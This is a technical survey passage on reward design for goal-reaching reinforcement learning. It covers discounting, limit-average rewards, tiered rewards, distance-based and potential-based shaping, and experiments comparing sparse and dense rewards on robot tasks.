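If the goal bonus is undiscounted and the episode ends at the goal, the return is 1 when the agent arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so the average return is the probability of success. He, Liu and Ji (2024), in *Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization*, state this result as a theorem and use it to plan sequences of robot skills from each skill's estimated chance of reaching its target. The theorem requires γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean a sure arrival on the third action or an 81 per cent chance of arriving on the first. Setting γ to 1 also brings back the risk that the agent pushes against a wall for ever.

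### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can't, in general, use a discounted reward to specify the goal of maximizing the probability of success if they have to choose the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the episode.

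Their counterexample has four states: the start, the goal, a waiting room and a dead end. At the start, the agent can take a direct action or a patient one. The direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to the dead end. The patient action leads to the waiting room, where the agent has no further choices. On each step it stays there with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal.

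The proof plays two versions of this environment against each other:

1. Suppose p and q are both 1. The direct action always succeeds, and the patient action leaves the agent in the waiting room for ever. A suitable reward must therefore give the direct action a higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, rewards after a certain number of steps add almost nothing to the return. Choose that number so that everything later is worth at most half of ε.
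3. Now lower q very slightly. The agent is certain to leave the waiting room eventually, but it will almost certainly still be there after the chosen number of steps. Its return is almost the same as if it had stayed for ever.
4. Lower p slightly as well, by so little that the direct action still has the higher return.

In the new version, the patient action reaches the goal with probability 1 and the direct action reaches it with probability p < 1. The direct action still has the higher expected return.

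With the step penalty, p = 0.99 and q = 0.999 are enough for a counterexample. The patient action always succeeds but takes 1,001 steps on average, for a return of −9.91. The direct action fails 1% of the time and has a return of −0.10. The patient action has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.99999, and a longer wait would require a higher γ.

Many designers would accept a 1 per cent risk to save a thousand steps. So the theorem shows only that a discounted return can't stand in for the probability of success, not that discounting leads to bad choices. The theorem rules out a reward that works whatever the transition probabilities turn out to be. A designer who already knew them could pick one policy with the highest chance of success and give a reward of −1 for every departure from it, as with the list of fastest actions.

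### Averaging the rewards

Alur and colleagues attribute the problem to discounting, which makes the return depend mainly on the first few steps. They propose the *limit-average reward* instead, which is the limit of the average reward per step over the first t steps as t grows. They combine this with a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward accordingly. For a goal the agent has to reach, the machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent gets there and 1 per step from then on. The average is 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success. In the four-state example, the expected average is 1 for the patient action and 0.99 for the direct action, for any q below 1. The reward also stays at 1 if the agent passes through the goal and leaves, because the machine's state records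 that the agent reached it.

This remedy, the limit average, does not reward speed. The average is 1 whether the agent arrives on the second step or the two-millionth. In the nine-cell grid, every policy that reaches the goal ties for the highest reward, so the limit average fails the agreement condition even though the ordinary step penalty meets it there.

It is also sensitive to tiny errors. Suppose the agent estimates q as one minus a billionth and the true value is exactly 1. Under the estimate, the patient action is the best choice and is certain to succeed, but in the real environment it never succeeds. A small change in the transition probabilities changes discounted returns only slightly. Alur and colleagues give a similar example for the task of staying within a set of safe states. They then prove that no learning algorithm can offer the usual guarantee for such tasks, which is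 a limit on the number of times the algorithm proposes a clearly inferior policy. The limit would have to depend only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. They extend this result to reaching a goal. Such a guarantee is impossible because a learner may never see the rare event that distinguishes a long wait from an endless one.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends the remedy to all ω-regular objectives, a broad class of conditions on endless behaviour that includes "visit A infinitely often" and "reach B without ever entering C". The paper proves that each such objective has a reward machine for which maximising the limit-average reward also maximises the chance of success, whatever the transition probabilities are. This settles a question Alur and colleagues had left open. The general machine can be very large, because it has to keep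 track of which transitions the agent has seen so far.

In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and never returns has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a finite number of early steps doesn't affect the average. Without memory, no reward can distinguish the two cases, even if the designer knows all the transitions.

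The paper also shows how to learn such policies using ordinary discounted methods. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k and a smaller permitted error each time. With probability 1, all its policies after some round are optimal for the average reward. But there is no bound on when that round comes, so nobody can tell from the algorithm's progress whether it has already happened.

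Raising γ in this way also suggests a compromise between success and speed. In a finite environment, once γ is close enough to 1, the goal bonus ranks fixed policies by their probability of success, and breaks ties in favor of fewer expected steps on the attempts that succeed. The table shows this order at γ = 0.99, with the safe route first, then gamble B, then gamble A. But the γ required depends on the transition probabilities, and in the four-state example the threshold is 0.99999.

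### Turning rewards into goals

ICLR Blogposts also present a result that seems to contradict Alur and colleagues. It converts any discounted reward problem into a problem of reaching a goal with the highest possible probability. The conversion first rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then adds a success state and a failure state that the agent can never leave. If the agent takes an action with rescaled reward r, one of three things happens:

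- with probability γ, the environment continues as before;
- with probability (1 − γ)r, the agent moves to the success state;
- with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r), it moves to the failure state.

The chance of entering the success state on step h is (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) times the expected reward on that step in the original environment. These chances add up to (1 − γ) times the original discounted return, so the policy with the highest return is the most likely to reach the success state.

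The conversion changes both the environment and the goal, so there is no contradiction. We can apply it to the three choices in the table, with a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, 0 for every other step, and an agent that stays at the goal once it arrives. At γ = 0.9, the safe route reaches the new success state with probability 0.39, gamble A with 0.50 and gamble B with 0.57. The safe route was certain to reach the original goal, but in the converted environment every step carries a 10 per cent chance that the episode stops, and the agent has to get through nine of these steps before it starts to collect rewards. The gambles do better there because hurrying improves the chance of success.

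The conversion also starts with a reward and builds a goal, whereas Alur and colleagues started with a goal and looked for a reward. They allowed changes to the environment, provided that someone could simulate the changed environment without knowing the original transition probabilities. Even then, they found no general way to turn reaching a goal into a discounted reward problem whose nearly optimal solutions are all nearly optimal for the original goal. They proved that none exists among conversions that take at most one step in the original environment for each step in the new one.

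The conversion has shown little practical benefit so far. The post tests it on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Each method learned from 100,000 recorded transitions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, quickly reached a 100 per cent success rate on the original problem. Four goal-reaching methods struggled to match it on the converted problem. The post attributes this to the extra randomness and to the loss of step-by-step feedback, since the rewards now appear only as chances of stopping. In a second test, where the agent has to swim up a river, a goal-reaching method did at least as well as Q-learning when the river was long.

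### Choosing rewards for goals and hazards

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can still rule out the worst mistakes. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, consider environments with goal states, obstacle states that the agent should avoid, and background states. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode. They require the rewards for entering these states to satisfy

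r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering through background states forever. The goal must be worth more than this, which is the condition already derived for episodes that end on arrival, and the obstacle must be worth less. For the step penalty at γ = 0.9, the middle term is −10, so a pit with a reward of −1 breaks the rule. The repair that sets the pit's reward to −10 lies exactly on the boundary. A reward of −11 satisfies the rule and makes falling in strictly worse than wandering forever, which matters when the agent can't reach the goal.

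Zhou and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest return under their rule is never dominated by another policy. Policy A *dominates* policy B if, by every time t, A is at least as likely as B to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a difference at some time. Under the rule, the later the agent reaches a goal or hits an obstacle, the less this changes the return. Reaching goals earlier or more often therefore raises the return, as does hitting obstacles later or less often, so A must have a higher return than B.

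When outcomes are deterministic, this is enough for agreement. Wherever the agent can reach the goal, a shortest route has a higher return than any longer route and any route that hits an obstacle or never ends. All shortest routes have the same return, so the actions that maximise return are exactly those that reach the goal fastest.

When outcomes are uncertain, the rule leaves some trade-offs unresolved. The safe route doesn't dominate either gamble, and neither gamble dominates it, because both gambles have a better chance of success during the first nine steps and the safe route is ahead from the tenth until at least the nineteenth. Zhou and colleagues treat such policies as equally acceptable. They ask, for example, whether a 5 per cent higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8 per cent higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and they don't think a designer should have to answer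 every such question in advance. If a designer does have a firm answer, their rule isn't enough to specify it.

It is easy to choose rewards that break the rule. Zhou and colleagues took a textbook grid with one goal and one lava cell, where the agent sometimes slips, and drew 1,000 random sets of rewards. They required only that the reward for lava be lower than for the background, and the reward for the background lower than for the goal. For 90.5 per cent of these sets, the resulting policy was dominated. In one example, the rewards are −1 for lava, −0.9 for the background and 0 for the goal. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a return of −9, so entering the lava for −1 is better, as with the pit. The exact percentage depends on this grid and on how they drew the rewards, but the result shows that putting the three rewards in the right order is far from enough. Breaking the rule doesn't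 always lead to a bad policy. Rewards of −1, −0.1 and 1 reach the rule's boundary without satisfying it, yet they produced a policy that no other policy dominated.

Zhou and colleagues extend the rule to environments with subgoals by sorting states into more than three tiers. All rewards are 0 or less, and each tier's reward must be less than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above it. This makes the agent move into higher tiers as fast as possible, and in several of their tests agents learned faster when they added tiers. But with extra tiers, the reward function can stop agreeing with the goal. Suppose the rewards are −11 for the background, −1 for a subgoal tier and 0 for the goal, which satisfies the extended rule at γ = 0.9. A direct route through background states reaches the goal in four steps and has a return of −29.8. Another route enters the subgoal tier on its first step and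 reaches the goal on its eleventh. Its return is −6.5, so the agent takes it even though it is nearly three times as long. To avoid this, the designer has to place the tiers so that a faster way into the next tier is never a slower way to the goal, which requires some knowledge of the routes.

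## Mathematical results on rewards based on distance

Under the step penalty, an agent that has never reached the goal has received −1 on every step, whatever it did, so it has no reason yet to prefer one action to another. It may take a long time to reach the goal for the first time. If only one of four actions is right at each step, an agent that acts at random completes a ten-step route about once in a million attempts. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* that this difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the task. Designers therefore often add a reward term based on distance to the goal, which gives the agent feedback on almost every step.

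Purves and colleagues list two ways to do this. D(s, g) is any measure of the distance between a state and a goal, such as a straight line in metres, and f is an increasing function:

- *absolute credit* is f(−D(s′, g)), which depends on how close the agent now is;
- *relative credit* is f(D(s, g) − D(s′, g)), which depends on how much closer the last step brought it.

They don't prove that either form agrees with SAT, and in general neither does. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use γ = 0.9 and f(x) = x, and the episode ends on arrival.

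### Absolute credit

Suppose the agent starts at distance 4 from the goal, in a straight line. It can walk there in five steps, one of them sideways around a fence, passing through distances 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. It can also go to a station that lies further from the goal and take a train. That route takes three steps, through distances 6, 5 and 0. The returns are

train: −6 − 0.9 × 5 − 0 = −10.5

walk: −3 − 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 1 − 0.729 × 1 − 0 = −6.34

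The agent walks, even though the train is two steps faster. Absolute credit penalizes the agent at each step for its distance from the goal, and the train route first takes it further away from the goal.

The reward agrees with the goal again if D is the true number of remaining steps, d(s, g). One action can bring the agent at most one step closer, so after t actions it is still at least d(s, g) − t steps away. On a shortest route it is exactly that far away, so it gets the best possible reward at every step. Any action that isn't fastest leads to a state at least d(s, g) steps away. Its immediate reward is at least 1 lower than that of a fastest action, and the agent can't recover the loss later. With this measure, the train's return is −2.9 and the walk's is −9.05. The argument works for every γ, including 0, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But, as with the list of fastest actions,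 the designer has to know the length of every shortest route.

When D is the straight-line distance, the choice of f can determine which route has the higher return. Squaring the distance gives returns of −58.5 for the train and −14.1 for the walk, which makes the bias worse. Taking the square root gives −4.46 for the train and −4.54 for the walk, so the train has the higher return. A flatter f reduces the difference in penalty between being far from the goal and being fairly near it. In the limit, f is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, which is the step penalty. However, a flatter f also gives less guidance, and the square root would still fail on a route with a longer detour.

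The sign of the reward also matters. A designer might instead reward closeness with 10 − D at each step. An agent that stays at distance 1 forever then gets 9 per step, for a return of 90, while entering the goal ends the episode with a single reward of 10. This happens even if D is the true number of steps. Under the original absolute credit, a pit causes the same problem as under the step penalty. An agent that falls into a pit one step away, at distance 5, gets a return of −5, which is higher than the return from either the train or the walk.

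### Relative credit and loops

Relative credit pays for progress and charges for retreat. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the distances along a route. At γ = 1 the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + …

Every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last distance is 0 at the goal, so every route that reaches the goal has a return of D₀. The train and the walk both have a return of 4, as does a route that takes a thousand extra steps. This reward has the same problem as the undiscounted goal bonus, since every action that leaves the goal within reach has the same value.

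With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The agent pays for distance D₁ at full weight when it arrives there and gets it back one step later, multiplied by γ. The difference is (1 − γ)D₁, and the same happens at every later step:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the absolute-credit return with its sign reversed. Relative credit therefore ranks all routes to the goal in the same order as absolute credit. The return is 4 − 0.1 × 10.5 = 2.95 for the train and 4 − 0.1 × 6.34 = 3.37 for the walk, so the agent still walks. By the same formula, relative credit agrees with the goal if D is the true number of steps and γ is below 1.

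The two forms differ when the episode ends somewhere other than the goal. An agent that falls into the pit at distance 5 receives a penalty for that distance that is never offset, just as if it had stood there forever. The return from the fall is 4 − 5 = −1, so relative credit removes the incentive to jump. A pit very close to the goal could still attract the agent.

The cancellation also depends on charging retreat at the same rate as progress. Suppose retreat costs only a tenth of what progress earns. This f is still increasing, so it fits Purves and colleagues' definition. An agent that starts at distance 2 can move to distance 1, back to 2, and so on for ever:

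1 − 0.09 + 0.81 − 0.0729 + … = (1 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.81) = 4.79

Going straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.90, which is less than the loop returns, so the agent never arrives. In this example, going straight is better only if the penalty for retreat is more than 0.71 times the reward for progress. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.97. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a similar loop in a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for progress and not penalized for retreat.

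### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such guidance without changing which policies are best. They trace several well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that lack this form. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. In the goal-conditioned case, a state of the paired process includes the goal, so the potential can depend on the goal as well.

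*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the theorem with an example without discounting. An agent moves along a row of four states towards a goal worth 100, and each move before that earns −1. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent does best by repeating them for ever. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to each move's reward, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, as it did under the original reward.

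The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the original reward, where E is the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s, g, a) = E[R + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, g, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s, g) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s′, g) and take it away again inside the maximum, which is allowed because it does not depend on a′:

Q\*(s, g, a) − Φ(s, g) = E[R + γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) + γ max over a′ of (Q\*(s′, g, a′) − Φ(s′, g))]

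The first three terms in the bracket are the new reward, R + F. So Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the new reward. If γ is below 1 and the rewards and potentials are bounded, that equation has only one solution, so the new action values are

Q\*(s, g, a) − Φ(s, g)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change which actions have the highest value. The proof also covers uncertain outcomes, so the gambles in the previous section keep their order too. Klassen's slides add that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. For γ = 1, the slides assume that every policy eventually enters a final state with no further rewards, and set the potential there to 0.

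We can now add distance to the step penalty safely by setting Φ = −D. The added reward is D(s, g) − γD(s′, g), which is relative credit with the second distance multiplied by γ. This raises every return by the starting distance. From distance 4, the train returns −1.90 + 4 = 2.10 and the walk returns −3.44 + 4 = 0.56. From distance 2, moving back and forth forever returns −10 + 2 = −8, while going straight to the goal returns −1 + 2 = 1.

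Ordinary relative credit is unsafe because it lacks the γ. If we add relative credit to the step penalty without the γ, the train still scores higher than the walk, 1.05 to −0.07. But if we measure distance in units a quarter as long, every distance becomes four times as large, and the walk scores higher, 10.03 to 9.90. With the γ, the order is the same in any unit.

Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make the agent choose a suboptimal policy. Other additions can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, adding absolute credit to the step penalty preserves agreement if D is the true number of remaining steps.

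### Potentials where an episode ends

The theorem needs care when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards along an episode that visits states s₀ to s_N. If U is the original return, the shaped return is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term can't affect the agent's choices because the starting state is fixed, but the middle term can, because the agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends. In Grześ's counterexample, the agent can enter one of two final states, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

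Grześ's solution is to set Φ to 0 at whichever state ends the episode. His earlier proposal, setting the shaping reward to 0 on the last step, doesn't work because a difference in potential between the states just before the end has the same effect. His rule also covers time limits. If an episode stops after 20 steps, its last state has to have a potential of 0 in that episode, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

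Φ = −D can break this rule when the goal has a tolerance, because the distance may then be above 0 when the goal is reached. Plappert and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, for example, have a tolerance of 5 cm. Suppose the arm can deliver a box 4 cm from the centre of the target on its first action, or exactly at the centre on its second. The step penalty gives 0 and −1, so the first delivery is better. If the designer measures D in centimetres and leaves the final potential in place, the first delivery gets an extra −0.9 × 4 = −3.6 and the second gets nothing extra, so the agent chooses the slower delivery.

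The theorem preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, including any that miss the goal. If the world with the train also has a pit one action away, then under the step penalty jumping into the pit returns −1 and taking the train returns −1.90, so the agent jumps. Shaping by Grześ's rule adds 4 to both returns, giving 3 and 2.10, and the agent still jumps. If the designer breaks the rule and leaves the pit, at distance 5, with a potential of −5, jumping returns only −1.5 and the agent takes the train. This repair depends on the pit's distance from the goal. With a pit at distance 0.5, jumping would return 2.55, still more than the train's 2.10, so the designer has to fix the original reward before shaping it.

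### What shaping changes during training

If the best policies stay the same, shaping can help only by making them easier to find. Shaping subtracts Φ from the value of each action, so when Φ equals the best possible return, V(s, g), every fastest action has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then choose well by looking one step ahead. According to Klassen, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate of V(s, g) in their grid experiment. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so the researchers divided the number of rows and columns to the goal by 0.8 and reversed the sign.

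Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping rewards have the same effect as using the potential as the agent's initial value estimates, which experience can then correct. An agent initialized this way makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without the potential and receives the shaping rewards. For a broad class of action-selection rules, the two agents also behave identically.

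With a bad guess, the agent may still need much more experience to learn. The first step of the train route earns −1 + 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −2.4, while the first step of the walk earns −1 + 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. The train route makes up for this only on its last step, which earns 5, so an agent that stops going to the station too early will never discover that reward.

Koprulu and colleagues build their potential from experience instead of geometry. They first use data from earlier tasks to learn to estimate how many steps it takes to get between nearby states. Given a few demonstrations of a new task, they then estimate how many steps it takes to reach the nearest useful point of a demonstration and follow it to the goal. Early in training, they give the agent a smaller discount factor than the shaping reward uses. An agent with a discount factor of 0 follows only the potential. The mismatch between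 the discount factors removes the guarantee, as it does for relative credit, because the distances no longer cancel. They restore the guarantee by raising the agent's discount factor until it equals the one in the shaping reward.

### Shaped values and the triangle inequality

Some agents use neural networks that can represent only distance-like values. This restriction is sensible under the step penalty, because the smallest total penalty for getting from one state to another obeys the triangle inequality, as route lengths do. It also leaves fewer functions to search during training. Shaping changes the values, so the network may no longer be able to represent them.

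Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, propose a condition under which the shaped values keep the triangle inequality. The title refers to distances that can differ by direction and can be 0 between different states. Their condition is that the potential is never lower than the true value under the step penalty:

φ(s, a, g) ≥ Q\*(s, a, g)

The potential φ is calculated by putting an estimated number of steps into the formula for the step penalty's value. The networks require the shaped value, Q\* − φ, to be at or below 0, so φ must be at least Q\*. This holds if the estimate never exceeds the true number of steps, which is the same requirement that route-planning algorithms place on their distance estimates.

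The condition doesn't guarantee the triangle inequality, though. Suppose a trip around a corner has two legs of two steps each. The potential is exact for each leg, but it uses the straight-line distance for the whole trip and gives three steps instead of four. The condition holds for each leg and for the whole trip. Each leg has a shaped cost of 0, but the whole trip has a shaped cost of 3.44 − 2.71 = 0.73, which violates the inequality. Valieva and Banerjee's proof adds the first leg's shaped rewards, computed for the intermediate goal, to the second leg's, computed for the final goal. It treats the sum as the return for the final goal, which is wrong because the shaping rewards depend on the goal. The inequality does hold if φ is a constant fraction of Q\*, between 0 and 1.

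A second difficulty concerns agreement directly. Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the term subtracted from Q\* varies between actions. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case. If φ were exact, every action would have a shaped value of 0, and the agent couldn't distinguish fast actions from slow ones. An agent can avoid this by adding φ back before comparing actions.

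Valieva and Banerjee tested their method on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand, with five runs for each setting. A potential based on the angle between the current and desired goal vectors significantly improved learning in four tasks and significantly worsened it in none. A potential equal to the plain distance often broke their condition and slowed learning in six tasks. The benchmark's own distance reward did worse than the step penalty in all 12. They tuned the potential on the same tasks with one network. With a second network and no new tuning, the angle-based potential significantly worsened learning in one task. An earlier version of the paper, Valieva and Banerjee (2024), *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, states that rewards meeting the condition can never make learning slower, but the published version calls this a conjecture.

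These results fit a simpler explanation than the triangle inequality. The shaped value is positive where φ is below Q\*, and the network can't output positive values.

### Quadratic costs and the chance of being at the goal

Control engineers usually penalise the squared distance to a target. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, compare this classical objective with a goal-conditioned one, which rewards the agent for how likely it is to be at the target. Let p_t be the probability density that the next state is exactly the target. The goal-conditioned objective sums γ^t p_t, and the classical one sums γ^t log p_t. If the noise is Gaussian, log p_t is minus half the squared distance between the expected next state and the target, plus a constant.

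Their main theorem relates the two for any policy:

(1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t log p_t] ≤ log((1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t p_t])

The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so both sides involve a weighted average over time. The left side is the average of the logarithms and the right side is the logarithm of the average. By Jensen's inequality, the left side can't be greater than the right. The two are equal only if p_t never changes, for example when the agent is already at the target and stays there.

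When outcomes are certain, Lawrence and Mesbah replace p_t with exp(−D²/2), a bell-shaped reward that is 1 at the target and falls quickly towards 0 as D grows. We can then apply the inequality to the train and the walk if the agent stays at the goal after it arrives.

| Route | Quadratic return | Bell-shaped return | Left side of the inequality | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 3 steps | −29.25 | 8.10 | −2.93 | −0.21 |
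| Walk, 5 steps | −7.07 | 7.63 | −0.71 | −0.27 |

The inequality holds for both routes, but the gap is much larger for the train. The walk scores better under the quadratic cost, and the train scores better under the bell-shaped reward. A policy with a good quadratic return is therefore sure to do reasonably well on the bell-shaped objective, but a policy with a terrible quadratic return may do even better on it. Lawrence and Mesbah explain that, for an agent that starts far away, the quadratic return depends mostly on the distances at the start, while the bell-shaped return depends mostly on the arrival time.

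They also argue that, in a linear system with Gaussian noise, the best goal-conditioned policy does strictly better on the goal-conditioned objective than any standard linear controller designed for quadratic costs. This shows that the two objectives have different solutions, but it doesn't show that either is the right choice.

The bell-shaped reward doesn't always agree with SAT either. A state at distance 0.1 earns 0.995 per step, almost as much as the target. If the agent can reach that state on its first action and stay there, its return is 9.95, compared with 8.10 for taking the train and staying at the goal. But if SAT requires a distance below 0.05, an agent that stays at 0.1 never satisfies it. For the reward to agree with SAT, it also has to continue after arrival. If the episode ended at the goal, taking the train would return only 0.81, less than the 6.07 from staying at distance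 1 forever.

Lawrence and Mesbah compared objectives on a simulated double pendulum while keeping the training method the same. The controller had full knowledge of the physics and had to swing two linked rods upright from rest. They trained it over 75 time steps with each objective and each of two optimisation algorithms. Only the controller trained with the bell-shaped objective and the more advanced algorithm kept the rods consistently upright. The one trained with the quadratic objective and the same algorithm balanced them briefly. They conclude that the nearly optimal policy for the bell-shaped objective is strictly better, but the test doesn't establish that the quadratic policies were nearly optimal, since training may have failed to find better ones.

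At distance 6, the bell-shaped reward is about 0.00000002, too small to guide an agent that has never been near the goal. Designers had used distance to avoid this problem. Lawrence and Mesbah address it by requiring a planning horizon long enough for the planned route to come close to the goal.

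## Experiments that compare reward functions on the same task

Several groups have trained agents on the same task with different rewards to see how much the step penalty's lack of early guidance matters and how much harm distance-based rewards do. The results depend heavily on the training method, and one method makes the step penalty much easier to learn from.

### Learning from failed attempts

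Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this method, hindsight experience replay, for *sparse* rewards, which are the same on almost every step. After a failed attempt, the agent stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that it did reach, and learns from both versions. Suppose the agent in the nine-cell grid has only three steps to get from (1, 1) to (3, 3). It moves up, right and up, ending at (2, 3). It receives −1 for each step, the same as for pushing against the wall. If the goal had been (2, 3), the same moves would have earned −1, −1 and 0.

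Relabelling requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing a different goal. It also requires a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies, and a reward formula that works for any goal. The goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action, so the relabelled record is accurate, and the reward formula stays the same. Relabelling therefore doesn't change which actions are best when outcomes are certain, but it can mislead the agent when they are uncertain. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal chance and the agent relabels every attempt with the state it reached, all the relabelled attempts at X succeed, even though the action reaches X only half the time.

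Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the puck. With the step penalty alone, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five runs. The best replacement goals were those the agent reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight for each original goal. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the data still had the original goals.

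Relabelling still depends on chance. *Hindsight Experience Replay* describes it as an implicit curriculum, in which the replayed goals are at first ones a random agent can reach and gradually become harder. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that if the real goals are very far from the start, the agent may never get close and then learns only from failures. Researchers still build on the method. For example, *GCHR* (2025) starts from the same relabelling step.

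### Distance rewards on the same robot tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the step penalty with

λ|g − x|^p − |g − x′|^p

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the step. This is absolute credit when λ is 0 and relative credit when λ is 1. None of the versions they tried solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

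They suggest two explanations. One is that the reward differs too much from the test of success. Under squared distance, which did best among these rewards, pushing a box from 30 cm away to 10 cm away cuts the penalty per step by 89 per cent, but the attempt still fails. The other is that the reward discourages exploration by penalizing clumsy attempts. If the agent pushes the box a distance r in a random direction, the squared distance to the target rises by r² on average. An agent that can't aim yet therefore does better by leaving the box alone, and some of their agents did learn not to touch it. Under the step penalty, a bad push doesn't reduce the reward, because the agent receives −1 anyway.

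The reward function gives the highest return to the wrong behavior only under the first explanation. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, but poor exploration seems the more likely cause, at least for pushing. The table has no obstacles, so an agent that could push accurately would earn the most by pushing the box to the exact target. Valieva and Banerjee later found that the benchmark's distance reward did worse than the step penalty on all 12 manipulation tasks, which also fits this explanation.

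### Three rewards for a reaching task

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three formulations of a task in which a simulated two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target. The easy and hard versions of the task differ in the size of the target.

| Formulation | Reward on each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, minus the distance outside it | After 1,000 steps |
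| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 outside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 until arrival | When the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

If a minimum-time agent ran out of time, the researchers moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target and continued the episode. They also penalized the agent for the time a reset would take. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385. The agent therefore can't escape the penalties by running out of time.

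The researchers trained 30 agents with each formulation, using the same learning algorithm and settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest and least predictably with the minimum-time formulation. They then tested each final policy on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

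However, the agents differed in how their episodes ended as well as in their reward. The minimum-time agents had to nearly stop to end an episode, so they had a direct reason to learn to brake, and braking helps an agent stay in the target. They also got a new target as soon as they arrived, while the other agents kept the old one for the rest of their 1,000 steps. Once the minimum-time agents could arrive quickly, they therefore got more practice at reaching targets in the same number of training steps.

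The contact reward is the goal bonus, which has the same best policies as the step penalty when every episode has the same length. Any difference between the best policies for the contact and minimum-time formulations must therefore come from the rule for ending the episode. Using the same ending rule for all three formulations would better isolate the effect of the reward.

Vasan and colleagues also scored the agents under each other's formulations. On the hard version, the minimum-time agents earned more guiding reward than the agents trained on it, so the guiding agents had probably not found the best policy for their own reward. Their slower movements show that training fell short, not that the guiding reward favours slow routes. Under the minimum-time formulation, the guiding and contact agents did badly because they struggled to slow down enough at the target, which their own training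 had not required.

### Early successes by accident

A separate experiment by Vasan and colleagues kept the minimum-time formulation and varied only the time limit before a reset, so the reward can't explain the differences in learning. They first counted how often an untrained agent choosing actions at random reached the goal in 20,000 steps. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but can also leave it stuck somewhere unhelpful. The limit strongly affected this count, and agents generally learned better with limits that gave higher counts.

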